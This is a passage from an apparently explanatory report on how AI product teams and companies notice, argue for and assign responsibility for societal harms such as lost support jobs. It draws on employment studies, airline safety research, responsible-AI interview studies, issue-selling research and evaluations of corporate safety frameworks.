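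Reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, model risks worldwide and over long periods, and they responded to climate change much earlier than insurers did. Munich Re had treated it as an important issue for more than 40 years when Bansal and colleagues wrote in 2018. Both kinds of company lose money on storms, so reinsurers' broader and longer-term modeling probably explains part of the difference in response. Their financial exposure may explain some of it too, because reinsurers cover losses above a set threshold.

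The support agent's team works in two-week cycles and sees only its own clients, so it looks at too short a period and too few organizations to detect job losses. Queries are also the wrong unit to count, because a query the agent resolves doesn't show who would otherwise have answered it.

The team can't solve this by watching everything closely. Bansal and colleagues propose that the more detail an organization tries to see across a given range, the more attention it needs. They cite a report that, before the 2015 Paris attacks, French intelligence agencies needed 30 to 40 investigators to assess one suspect and had a list of 11,000. If a company asked 200 clients for their staff numbers every month for five years, it would have 12,000 figures, and someone would have to find out what caused the unusual ones.

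Bansal and colleagues found little guidance on choosing the right grain and extent. When little is known about a system, ecologists advise starting with a small area in fine detail and then widening the view. Bansal and colleagues suggest one could also start broad and coarse, then look more closely wherever something seems wrong. For job losses, starting broad takes an agent team less work because economists and statistical offices have already collected the data.

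### What the 2026 jobs data would tell a team

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, found no widespread job loss in US payroll records from the company ADP up to June 2026. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 11% since November 2022, while employment in less exposed occupations had grown by about 10%. This left the exposed group about 19% behind (89 compared with 110, if both started at 100), up from 15% in the July 2025 data. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

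Here too, the measure can be too coarse, because total employment would not reveal a change confined to young workers in some occupations. A brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, charts two examples of occupations exposed to AI, one of which is customer service representatives. In both, employment among older workers stayed fairly stable or grew, and the brief presents young workers as the first to feel disruption from AI.

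The gap appears to come mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, rather than from more people leaving or losing their jobs. That makes it even harder for an agent team to notice. Suppose a client normally hires eight young people a year for its support desk and this year hires six. Nobody loses a job, so there is no redundancy notice, and the client may have no reason to mention it. The drop could also be due to chance or a poor year for sales.

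Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or allow for exposure to interest-rate rises and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use. The gaps are also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Estimates that allow for changes in firms' overall hiring depend more than before on how the researchers set them up.

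Evidence from other countries is mixed. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post of October 2026, that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since the end of 2022. But they also report that fewer contracts are ending, and that firms reporting intensive use of AI have total employment much like that of other firms. Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI is to blame for the fall in youth hiring in Canada, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

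AI can replace workers, but it can also raise productivity and so increase the demand for labour. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that empirical studies can't yet determine the overall effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest.

If researchers with national data disagree about cause and size, a team can't expect to find the answer in its own client accounts. Economists can see a pattern without knowing which products contributed to it, and a team can't see that pattern from what it knows about its own product. In the priority score, the probability of 0.5 and the loss of $1,000,000 would therefore both be guesses. A team that had read these studies could reasonably enter a much lower figure, or a higher one.

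### When another target is in trouble

The priority formula scores each risk separately, but a firm has several goals, and its results on one can change how it responds to another. Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve, of the business school INSEAD, studied this among airlines in *Safe or Profitable?* (2019).

After a serious accident, an airline can replace aircraft of models that seem less safe. This is expensive because the airline usually sells at a discount and buys at a premium. In INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*, Gaba and Greve describe how they combined data on passenger airlines' fleets with the accident records of airlines worldwide, counting only accidents that left an aircraft permanently unfit to fly. They compared aircraft sales at more and less profitable airlines and measured how favourable media coverage of each model was after an accident.

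Gaba and Greve found that less profitable airlines responded more to accidents than richer ones, even though they could less easily afford to. Among airlines with better-than-average safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55% after an accident, and those with high profits by 29%. Among airlines with worse-than-average records, those with low profits were 50% more likely to sell. Media coverage mattered less than accident rates, but the less profitable airlines were more inclined to sell when coverage was at its worst.

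Gaba and Greve's explanation is that a firm falling short on several goals reacts most strongly to the one its managers think it must meet to survive. A profitable airline can probably survive another accident and the scandal that follows, while a struggling one may not.

This helps to explain why the social enterprises that Stevens and colleagues studied seem to show the opposite pattern, giving social goals less attention when results were poor. A crash can put an airline out of business, but few companies would close because they neglected a social goal. An agent company in financial trouble might therefore work harder on the problem of deleted files, which could drive away its remaining clients, and drop any work on job losses.

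The low-profit airlines were not safer overall. In INSEAD's *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious than highly profitable ones*, Greve notes that top managers decide on aircraft sales and know what an accident would do to the firm. Staff further down may cut costs in ways that slightly reduce safety, without fully knowing the consequences. An auditor should therefore check whether a company's response to a risk extends beyond the decisions its senior managers make.

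Profit and safety may not be simply related either. Madsen, who also researches airline safety, suggested to BYU News that regulators might focus on airlines performing close to their financial goals rather than on the poorest ones.

The airline study can't show that attention works separately from incentives. A struggling airline has more to lose from a second crash, so a formula that included this larger loss would predict the same behaviour. The study also involves a harm that airlines always notice, whereas the main difficulty with job losses is noticing them. And selling an aircraft protects the airline more certainly than the public, because another airline may keep flying it.

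### What people in the industry report

In an early interview study, *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) spoke to 26 people who work on "responsible AI", a term for work on the fairness, transparency, privacy and safety of AI systems. Their most common difficulties were a lack of accountability, badly informed trade-offs over performance, and incentives that didn't fit the work. They also said that decisions were made only in response to outside pressure.

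Some companies had begun to use organization-wide frameworks and metrics for this work, but this was not yet common. The interviewees hoped that companies would one day count societal impact among their results. In terms of the priority score, they wanted the team's targets to reflect a larger share of the loss. The study is now mainly useful as history, because it focuses on fairness in machine learning and predates the widespread sale of AI agents.

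Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. Two of the researchers annotated the papers, and the whole group helped sort the findings into themes.

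More than 120 of the papers report that companies often don't prioritize responsible AI work over other AI development. The teams doing this work are short-staffed and have to fit it into schedules that product or model developers set. Leaders often resist when the work would cost money or delay a launch, though the prospect of regulation can change their minds. In some of the studies, practitioners at startups had an even harder time than those at large companies.

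The figure alone doesn't show which of the four explanations applies, and the review contains evidence for all of them:

- Noticing: studies from 2019 to 2022 often found developers who didn't see fairness or explainability as relevant to their work. Later studies found much more awareness.
- Ownership: companies increasingly build AI systems from other companies' models and data. Deng and colleagues borrow the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which nobody can see who is responsible.
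- Incentives: some practitioners avoid responsible AI work because other work comes with more resources.
- Ability: more than 120 papers report that even people assigned to the work often lack the expertise for it, and more than 100 describe tools and guidelines that are too general to use.

Of the 161 papers, at least 81 must report both low priority and a lack of expertise. Much of the industry therefore seems to have problems with both incentives and ability, and solving one may only expose the other.

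Deng and colleagues found complaints about priority in papers from 2019 through 2025, even as awareness grew. Those complaints should have faded if ignorance were the main obstacle, so telling people about fairness and privacy problems is probably not enough. Awareness of job loss may be at an earlier stage. It isn't among the topics that Deng and colleagues list for their search, which include fairness, transparency, privacy, accessibility and safety.

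The 161 studies mostly record what practitioners think. Among them, 106 used interviews (with an average of 27 participants), 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three observed people at work, through contextual inquiry, and two ran controlled experiments. Many of the people interviewed do responsible AI work themselves, and people in most jobs could say their work deserves more staff, even if a finance director might consider the budget generous. The agreement among so many studies makes the complaint hard to dismiss, but it can't show what would happen if a company changed its incentives or appointed an owner.

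Most of the studies also deal with older kinds of machine learning. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings carry over to generative AI, which most current agents are built on. The pressures they describe, such as deadlines and tight budgets, are not specific to any technology, so those findings probably apply to agents too. The findings on tools are less likely to apply, because agents raise different technical problems.

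### Whether job losses are a product team's business

All of this assumes that a missing harm is a fault to correct, but a product team could answer that it is right to leave job losses to governments. A government can pay unemployment benefits, fund training and change taxes. It also has statistics for the whole economy, and voters can remove it. Four people building a support agent don't have those powers, and nobody elected them to decide how many support workers a country should have. If they hold back a feature to protect jobs, a client can buy it from a competitor. The Delphi study contains a similar argument.

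The team could add that its ordinary work already protects the public. A reliable agent gives customers correct answers about their bank accounts, and a secure one keeps criminals away from their data. Time spent on an uncertain harm to the labour market would be time taken from work with a fairly certain benefit. The mixed evidence from 2026 and the possibility that AI will increase demand for labour in some occupations both strengthen this argument.

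Much of this argument is persuasive. It gives a team good reason to spend far more time on reliability than on job losses and to leave the most expensive remedies to others, but less reason to ignore job losses entirely.

Governments need information that product teams have. The team knows which tasks its agent can now do alone, how quickly clients are handing those tasks over, and what the next version will be able to do. Public statistics will reflect these changes late, if at all. A team that says governments should handle job losses, but doesn't tell any government or policy department what it sees, leaves nobody responsible for the harm.

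The team also makes some of the choices that may affect employment. For example, a ministry is unlikely to decide whether a support agent answers customers itself or drafts replies for staff, so that decision falls to the product team. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where AI mostly complements workers. This is a correlation across occupations, so it doesn't prove that redesigning one product would save any jobs.

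Work on reliability can't replace this, because it protects the customers who ask the questions rather than the support workers. It may even make things worse for the workers, since a client is more likely to stop hiring once the agent rarely makes mistakes.

The division of labour is therefore sound if the team adopts it as a decision. In the example, the team could write on the ticket that it will not try to reduce job losses itself, that it will send the policy department its figures on automated queries twice a year, and that it will reconsider if a client asks for a version that assists staff. That might take a day. The auditor would then find that the team had weighed the harm, mostly declined to work on it, and given reasons that other people could dispute.

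## Persuading a product team to take up a societal harm

In the running example, the engineer who opened the ticket about job effects now knows that nobody is responsible for it. She wants the team to investigate but has no say over the backlog, so she has to persuade the product manager.

Dutton and Ashford's 1993 framework splits this task into two stages. *The Construction of A Strategic Issue* (Vacquier, Garreau and Dameron, 2024) calls them packaging and selling. In packaging, the seller describes the issue and connects it to things other people care about. In selling, she presents it to someone who can act on it. Along the way she has to decide whether to raise the issue, how to frame it, whom to involve, when to bring it up and whether to offer a solution.

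Researchers have mostly studied these choices by asking sellers about them. This shows what experienced people believe about persuasion more reliably than it shows what actually persuades a team.

### Whether to raise it

*Reading the wind* (Dutton, Ashford and colleagues, 1997) reports two studies of how middle managers decide whether to raise an issue. In one, managers named signs that it was a good or bad time to do so. The good signs they mentioned most were top managers who were willing to listen and a supportive culture. The bad signs were fear of negative consequences, downsizing and uncertainty.

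The other study dealt with image risk, the danger of looking bad for raising an issue. Managers thought people ran this risk when they broke the organization's norms for raising issues, raised an issue in a politically vulnerable way, or had a distant relationship with top management.

The engineer probably doesn't know the senior managers well, and her question casts doubt on something the company advertises. If the company is cutting its own staff, the subject will be even harder to raise. She can lower the risk by speaking to the product manager alone first, and by asking for information instead of making an accusation. The two studies describe what managers worry about but don't show how often the worry was justified, so some sellers may keep quiet for no good reason.

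### Whom to involve, when, and with what solution

Some of the most detailed evidence on these choices comes from a nonprofit hospital. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization* describes a 2001 study in which researchers asked 42 midlevel managers there about their attempts to direct top managers' attention to an issue, including attempts that failed. From the 82 accounts they collected, the researchers identified three categories of "moves":

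- Packaging: the manager set out the issue with the logic of a business plan, or tied it to other issues and goals.
- Involvement: the manager brought in peers and superiors, formally or informally.
- Process: the manager used formal channels, studied the issue before pitching it, and judged when to persist and when to involve others.

All the accounts are recollections from one hospital, so a manager may credit a good business plan for a decision that the director had already made. The researchers also defined an issue as something that could affect the hospital's performance. The safety of staff and patients qualified, but a harm to people with no connection to the hospital would not, unless it could in turn affect the hospital. The study is therefore mostly a guide to persuading a team to work on product risks.

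Vacquier and colleagues interviewed 42 middle managers in nine sectors, from food to consulting, and found that people selling an issue seldom start with a finished argument. They first share fragments of it informally with people they are close to, and the issue's importance emerges in those conversations. Later they link the issue to other people's interests, frame it as strategic, find ways to illustrate it, and present the result formally, for instance to a management committee. Nearly all the cases listed in the study were successes, so sellers who failed may have done the same things. The findings also rest only on the sellers' own accounts.

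Still, the pattern suggests that the engineer should talk to a few colleagues before she asks for time on the agenda. An account manager may have heard from a client that it has stopped recruiting. A developer can tell her how hard it would be to change the product. Some colleagues may already care about the subject for reasons outside work. According to research cited in *Embedded Activism to Develop Climate Solutions* (2025), employees bring their ties to social movements into organizations. These conversations may also give her a better question to raise in the meeting than the one on her ticket.

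The closest parallel to her problem is in Howard-Grenville's *Developing Issue-Selling Effectiveness over Time* (2007), which studies a group at a high-tech manufacturer that wanted engineers to consider environmental effects when they designed new manufacturing processes. The study used observation, archives and interviews covering six years. The group's moves changed markedly over that time because it built up assets and learned from earlier attempts. Its moves worked by fitting the assumptions that the people it was trying to persuade already held about their work, which Howard-Grenville calls schemas.

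In *Getting In*, a related conference paper on seven projects over eight years, Howard-Grenville adds that people disputed what the environmental issues meant and whether they were legitimate. The group overcame these disputes by framing the issues, negotiating support and mobilizing resources.

The study covers one company, and environmental harm is in some ways easier to sell than job losses, because a factory can measure its emissions and regulators often require it to. A group that has been at the company for six years also has advantages that one engineer with a ticket lacks. But the study follows an issue for years instead of relying on one remembered pitch, and it suggests that the engineer shouldn't judge her chances by the first refusal.

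There is less evidence on whether to bring a solution. Vacquier and colleagues studied only managers who wanted a particular solution, so they couldn't compare them with people who brought only a problem. Ocasio's distinction between issues and answers gives some reason to bring a solution, because a team without an answer tends to move on to the next item. But if the engineer proposes a redesign and the product manager thinks it's too expensive, the team may drop the question of jobs along with the redesign. A small first step, such as calling some clients, is harder to refuse and doesn't commit anyone to a remedy.

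### Business reasons and moral reasons

The engineer could tell the product manager that the company might lose a contract over job losses, or that it ought to care about the people its product affects. Research by Scott Sonenshein suggests that the engineer will favor the argument about the contract, whatever her own reasons for raising the issue.

*Crafting social issues at work* (Sonenshein, 2006) compared people's private views of social issues with the language they used in public. In the experiment, as described in *From the Bottom Line of Our Hearts* (Conner, 2007), MBA students chose a social issue that mattered to them and gave their private reasons for caring about it. Half then read about a company that embraced corporate social responsibility, and half about a company that avoided it. Each student wrote a memo to persuade a boss, a peer or a subordinate at that company to care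 about the issue.

The memos gave more economic reasons and fewer values-based reasons than the private statements did. The shift was larger when students wrote to a boss or to the company that avoided social responsibility. Rice Business' article on the research, *How Employees Shape The Companies That Help Reshape Society*, states more generally that people with more power show a smaller gap between what they believe and what they say.

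The experiment shows which arguments students chose when writing to imaginary colleagues. It doesn't show that the economic arguments work better. *Does the Moral Case Work at Work?* (Mayer, 2016) cites earlier research finding that managers also tend to avoid moral language when they try to influence employees. So everyone on a team might privately think job losses matter but conclude from the others' silence that it would be odd to say so.

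Mayer, Ashford and colleagues (2019), in *The money or the morals?*, tested whether people are right to prefer economic language. They ran three field surveys and one experiment in which people responded to a written scenario. According to the Center for Positive Organizations' *Fostering social change at work takes more than money*, the issues included environmental protection, health care and poverty, and success meant, for instance, that a manager spent time on the issue. The research is unusually relevant here because time is part of what "attention" means.

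Rice Business' *How To Get Company Buy In For Your Cause* describes two of the surveys. In one, 141 working adults recalled a time they had spoken to a superior about a major social issue. The other covered 176 people, including employees and the managers they had hoped to persuade. The employees reported how much they had used moral and business arguments, and the managers reported how successful the employees had been.

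Moral language worked best when the issue fitted the organization's values or mission, and faltered when it didn't. For example, managers at a water utility are easier to recruit to a campaign for clean drinking water than managers at a paper mill or an IT company. In Mayer's slides, from an earlier stage of the research, business arguments had no effect.

The differences were probably modest. A chart in Mayer's slides compares selling effectiveness for low and high moral language at low and high fit. Its axis runs only from 5 to 6, so the averages differ by at most one point on the rating scale. Rice Business calls the interaction between moral language and fit significant, but in statistics that means only that chance alone is an unlikely explanation, whatever the size of the effect.

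Field surveys also leave open whether moral language made managers sympathetic or employees used it because managers already were. Sonenshein's students used more moral language when they expected a sympathetic audience, and employees probably do the same. If so, some of the managers who heard moral arguments were already inclined to agree, and the surveys overstate the effect of the language. The vignette experiment avoids this problem, but it uses an invented situation.

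Mayer and colleagues also found evidence that moral language worked because managers expected to feel guilty if they did nothing. Being inspired to help others did not explain the result. It may be harder to make product managers feel guilty about job losses if they believe employment is the government's responsibility.

Different audiences also respond to different arguments. Mayer's slides report three further studies on how a company's stated reasons for valuing diversity affect managers' hiring. Business reasons worked better with white men, and moral reasons with women and members of minorities. Wickert and de Bakker, in *Pitching for social change*, note that researchers have paid little attention to how people sell social issues to managers who aren't especially sensitive to the moral side. Many agent teams may not be especially sensitive to it either.

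The engineer can start by finding out what her company says it is for. If its website promises to "make support work better for the people who do it", she could argue that the company is failing some of those people if clients stop hiring because of the agent. If the website promises only to cut the cost of support, she has no stated moral commitment to appeal to, and may do better arguing from the contract.

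### What worked for people selling responsible AI

Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, looked for arguments that had worked in companies using AI. Between July and September 2023, they interviewed 16 people from 13 companies in fields such as finance, health care and entertainment. Ten were scientists or engineers, two worked on products and four were managers or executives. All had seen or influenced how their company set priorities for responsible AI, by which the researchers mainly meant fairness, ethics and algorithmic bias.

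All 16 named fear of bad press as a major motivator. Six said it helped to have a list of other companies' public failures ready, and one called this "the most effective thing". Some used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases. Good press seemed to motivate companies much less.

An engineer worried about deleted files could use this approach, because a deletion makes a story with a date and a victim, but a client hiring six people instead of eight doesn't make the news. Fear of publicity can also discourage a company from looking for harms. One participant's company worked on responsible AI but was too afraid of criticism to mention it in public. Another participant worried that embarrassing documents would come out in a lawsuit. A spreadsheet of lost support jobs would be that kind of document, so a company lawyer might advise against making one.

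Only one participant, from a large manufacturer, compared labour effects with other concerns. The participant said fairness and privacy got "lots of great traction" there, while accountability, transparency and labour impacts were "a little murkier". One remark from 2023 is weak evidence, but it fits the IBM interviews, in which few developers chose the principle that included job displacement.

Nearly all the participants had presented responsible AI as useful to the product or the business, with details that depended on the listener. One participant noted that a data scientist and someone who manages model risk have very different needs. When a team wanted as much data as possible, another participant told them that users would talk more to a system that could explain itself, and so supply more data. Seven said that responsible AI could set their company apart from competitors, especially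 after publicity about firms that had cut or mistreated their responsible AI teams.

One participant also found that appealing to people's morals often worked, and described linking the work to a company's stated belief in "rigor and quality". Another found the work easier to raise after the company added "user-centricity" to its values. This resembles Mayer and colleagues' finding about fit, although Wang and colleagues didn't measure the effect of either kind of argument.

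Three participants had succeeded by combining numbers with a story about what a user experiences. They usually found the story easier to produce, and seven participants wanted better measurements. Nine said companies were far more likely to adopt work that was easy. Five had attached fairness work to a change already under way, such as a move to new hardware. One participant used "time-boxes", in which a team delays a release for a fixed number of weeks and has to show that it is working on the problem. But Wang and colleagues note that effort is hard to enforce, and that users can still be harmed after a team has tried its best.

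These are recollections from a small group that Wang and colleagues found through personal contacts, social media and referrals. The researchers asked what had worked, so they probably heard less about times when the same arguments failed. Two of the three worked for a company in the responsible AI business. The interviews also took place before AI agents were widely sold. The recollections are useful as a list of things to try, and the advice to make the work small and attach it to something already planned would take the engineer little effort to follow.

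### Turning a worry into a request

The engineer's original ticket amounts to one sentence: "This agent may displace support staff." A product manager can agree with it and do nothing, because it includes no request. The engineer could rewrite it as follows.

| Part | Original sentence | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Affected group | Support staff | People applying for entry-level support jobs at the 20 largest clients |
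| Measure | None | Entry-level hires in the year before each client adopted the agent, and in the past year |
| Decision | None | Whether the agent should draft replies for staff to approve, by default, in new accounts |
| Date | None | The planning meeting on March 1, 2027 |

She adds that the calls will take two days and changing the default will take one, so the team now has a specific proposal to accept or refuse.

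She chose hiring as the measure because redundancy figures would not show the kind of change that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. She chose 20 clients because a fall in hiring at just one could easily be chance. If each client used to hire eight people a year and now hires six, the total falls from 160 to 120. If hires were independent random events, the difference between two such totals would typically vary by about √(160 + 120), or 17, so a fall of 40 would be hard to attribute to chance. At a single client, the typical variation is about √(8 + 6), or nearly 4, which is larger than the fall of two.

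A bad year for the economy can reduce hiring at all 20 clients at once, and the figures wouldn't show whether the agent caused the drop. For comparison, she could ask companies that considered the agent but didn't buy it the same question, if they are willing to answer.

The rewriting also narrows the concern from everyone who does support work to people who apply to 20 client companies. It leaves out experienced staff and people who stop applying because they have heard there are no jobs. If hiring at these companies has held up, the team may close the ticket as "no effect found", even though the effect may take several years to appear or show up only across thousands of companies, as the work of Bansal and colleagues on scale would suggest.

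The decision is also smaller. The original sentence could have led to a discussion of whether to sell the agent as a replacement for staff at all, while the request concerns a default setting that a client can change in a minute. One of Wang's participants described accepting this kind of compromise: "you're never going to reach the radical thing that you want to reach". Wang and colleagues concede that their own recommendations may too readily accommodate the world as it is.

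A small request is still worth making if the ticket would otherwise go unassigned. The engineer can keep her original sentence at the top of the ticket and write underneath that the request covers only part of it, so that anyone who later closes the request will see that the wider question is still open.

### When the business case weakens

The main danger in presenting a societal harm as a business risk is that the company will stop working on the harm once the business risk goes away. In the invented priority score, the harm to support workers counted only as far as it reached the company's own targets, perhaps through one cancelled contract. Suppose the engineer argues that the client may cancel because its union objects to the agent, and the product manager schedules the work. Then the client renews for three years. The share of the harm that reaches the company falls to zero and so does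 the score, so the product manager removes the ticket. That is the right decision by the team's formula, even though the same number of people still can't find support jobs.

How well a company is doing matters too. Five of Wang's participants said they had more resources for this work when the market was good. Three described hiring pauses, and one said these made it easier for things to get missed. Ten said that responsible AI came second to the product's usefulness or financial success. Even when executives accept a business case, it may not lead them to invest more. An article in the Journal of Petroleum Technology discusses why executives don't invest more in corporate social responsibility when most of them believe there is a business case for it.

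A business argument can also lead the team to the wrong remedy. If the team sees the union's objection as the problem, a leaflet for the union might solve it without anyone having to look into hiring. The argument may even strengthen an aim that causes other harm. The participant who promised more data in return for an explainable system may have won some transparency, but also gave the team another reason to collect as much data as it could.

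Sonenshein acknowledged that when people tailor their arguments in this way, organizations may not recognize the true reasons behind their actions. If the ticket mentions only the contract and the engineer changes jobs, nobody who reads it later will know why she cared about the problem.

Moral arguments can weaken too. A new chief executive can rewrite the company's values, and the manager who would have felt guilty may leave. One of Wang's participants thought that responsible AI was already becoming less fashionable in 2023. Starting with business reasons is also reasonable, because an issue may outlast the argument that first got it onto the agenda. The environmental group that Howard-Grenville studied built up assets over several years. Similarly, a team that has called its clients once has contacts and figures that make the next round easier. Neither Mayer and colleagues nor Wang and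 colleagues tracked which issues lasted longer, so the danger is inferred more than measured.

The engineer can give two reasons on the ticket. The team is doing the work because clients may be hiring fewer people, and is doing it this quarter because one client's union has objected. If the client renews, the product manager has grounds to postpone the work, but would need a different argument to cancel it.

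## Deciding who is responsible for a societal harm

Suppose the product manager accepts the engineer's request and schedules the calls to clients. The work then needs a risk owner, a named person or group answerable for the risk, who may or may not have authority to delay a release. Without one, work on the ticket will probably stop when the engineer loses interest. IBM's developers already commonly complained about limited ownership, and teams can deny responsibility for job losses more easily than for a faulty component, which can be traced to the team that built it.

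### Four places to put the responsibility

A company can give the role to a volunteer or "champion" on the agent team, a central responsible-AI group, a senior executive, or a committee of the board. The table describes how each tends to work without special powers.

| Arrangement | What it sees | What it can stop | Whom it reports to | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champion on the team | Design choices, early and in detail | Nothing, unless the product manager agrees | The product manager | A deadline takes up the time, or the champion leaves |
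| Central group | Patterns across products, often late | Usually nothing | A head of research, policy or trust and safety | Teams consult it too late or not at all |
| Senior executive | Summaries from the whole company | Spending and some launches | The chief executive | Scandals crowd out slower harms |
| Board committee | A few reports a year | Plans that need the board's approval | The full board | Managers choose what it hears |

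Suppose the team will decide on Tuesday whether the agent answers customers on its own by default in new accounts. The champion knows about the meeting and can speak at it. The central group may only hear about the decision afterwards, but it can see that three of the company's products automate the same kind of work. An executive can change the product manager's targets, which would affect every later decision of this kind. The board committee will never discuss a default setting, but it can ask the chief executive what the company knows about its effect on jobs, which means someone has to find out.

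### Working without formal authority

In 2022 and 2023, most people working on responsible AI in technology companies had to rely on persuasion. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom did or had done this work at technology and consulting firms. Four worked in machine learning without an ethics role and described how people outside ethics work see it. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars. They contacted more than 150 people, but many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, so the most secretive companies may be missing from the study.

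Ali and colleagues call these workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to build support for a new practice themselves. Product teams were mostly friendly to them, but they ran into trouble when a recommendation meant giving something up and no senior person would defend it. One former engineer said that no vice-president wanted to back the ethics team when it got in the way of somebody's launch. A director at a large technology company said that he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that ethical issues "rarely surface" there, but academics had publicly criticized his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

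Some product managers may not have known whom to ask. The researchers contacted ten they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible-AI or AI ethics team at their company. The sample is tiny and drawn from personal contacts, but it suggests that a central group can exist for years without being known to the people who decide what to build.

Launch dates mattered more than almost anything else. Product managers controlled the time and money, and leaders set launch dates to beat investors' expectations. Teams often asked for an ethics review just before releasing a trained model, so any serious change meant a delay. Interviewees had better experiences when teams consulted them while the product was still an idea.

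Companies also judged teams by a few headline figures, such as revenue or monthly users. One intern, at a company that made its money by keeping users engaged, had the job of finding proof that the company would lose more by leaving its AI products as they were than by slowing them down. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there. The engineer with the ticket could likewise have to prove a future loss to justify accepting one now.

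Reorganizations gave the same intern three bosses in three months. Such changes cut ethics workers off from colleagues who knew what the company had already tried, and broke up relationships that had taken time to build. This probably hurts ethics workers who rely on persuasion more than security reviewers whose approval is compulsory, because the reviewers' authority doesn't depend on personal relationships.

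The work was also risky for the people who did it. One interviewee, who had started his company's AI ethics work, left because he expected to find a serious problem just before a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. He thought the people companies asked to deliver such news were often too junior to make the decision. Other interviewees said people from marginalized groups felt this pressure more, partly because they were often the most committed to the work.

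Ali and colleagues interpret these accounts as decoupling, which means keeping a formal policy or review in place while making daily decisions without it. A company can publish principles and hire people to apply them, then settle the important questions in a launch meeting that none of those people attend. The interviews can't show how common this is, since they mostly record the views of people whose advice had been ignored at some point.

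A few interviewees, by contrast, said their companies required an impact assessment at the start of development and committee approval for any product classed as a "sensitive use". They mostly liked this system, and many other interviewees pointed to privacy and security checks as examples to follow. The study didn't measure whether the assessments prevented any harm.

### Whether AI companies name a risk officer

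The interviews took place before AI agents were widely sold, and AI companies have since put much more in writing. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, 12 of them published safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. Laws in the European Union and California now refer to such documents. Much else may not have changed, since Deng and colleagues' review found complaints about low priority in papers published through 2025.

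In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 documents against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria have different weights and fall under four headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Governance includes who makes decisions, who can challenge them, and what auditors and the board do. The researchers gave each company a percentage score on each criterion, 780 scores in all, and explained each score with quotations from the company's document.

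The median company scored 18% overall and 20% on governance. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%.

Eight of the 12 companies had no dedicated executive risk officer or similar role in their frameworks, so the median score on this measure was zero. Anthropic scored 75% because its framework describes a similar position in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it fully. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues also found that many frameworks were unclear about who makes or can veto the final decision on matters such as pausing development.

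They then calculated what a company would score if it copied its best-performing peer on each criterion. It would score 75% on governance, 55 points above the median and the widest gap under any heading. One explanation they offer is that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while some methods for analysing AI risks don't exist yet. If so, most companies could name a responsible executive without waiting for new research.

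The scores describe what companies have written. A company may have a risk officer whom its framework doesn't mention, or describe one who is ignored in practice. The researchers scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and had to use their own judgment. Companies also revise their frameworks, so individual scores from 2025 may be out of date.

Even a perfect score would do little for support workers, because the frameworks focus on dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A risk officer appointed under one of them therefore has no obvious duty to look at employment. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for risks they hadn't already identified.

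### What chief sustainability officers changed

The best evidence on whether an executive with the right duties would make a difference comes from research on chief sustainability officers, who oversee a company's social and environmental conduct. Fu, Tang and Chen (2020), in *Chief sustainability officers and corporate social (Ir)responsibility*, studied large US companies in the S&P 500 from 2005 to 2014. Using the attention-based view, they treated the officer as someone who brings social issues to the attention of other top managers. They expected an officer to reduce harmful conduct more than to increase beneficial conduct, because people react more strongly to bad news than to good.

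The results largely matched. Chen describes them in INSEAD Knowledge's *How to Make the Most of a Chief Sustainability Officer*. The final sample had 442 firms, rated on community, diversity, employee relations, the environment and products. Firms with a chief sustainability officer scored 1.342 units higher on responsible activities, such as investing to cut carbon emissions, and 3.338 units lower on irresponsible ones, such as polluting. If the two scales are comparable, the gap was about two and a half times as large for irresponsible activities. These scores are ratings, so they don't measure how many people were better off.

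Harmful conduct fell more in industries with a bad reputation, such as tobacco, and in firms whose board had a sustainability committee. According to the paper's summary, a board committee also strengthened the officer's effect on beneficial conduct, but Chen writes that a committee weakened it, perhaps because the officer and the directors competed for resources or disagreed about what counted as good. A company that has both an officer and a committee should therefore decide in advance which of them settles such disagreements.

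Companies choose whether to appoint an officer, and those that do may already have been improving. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Catch Up with the Good and Stay Away from the Bad*, link these appointments to what other firms in the industry are doing, both good and bad. Chief executives' politics also matter. *Out of character* (2021) found that Fortune 500 companies were more likely to create a social-responsibility post after a conservative chief executive elsewhere had done so. Pressure from competitors could lead a firm both to appoint an officer and to clean up its factories, without the officer causing the clean-up.

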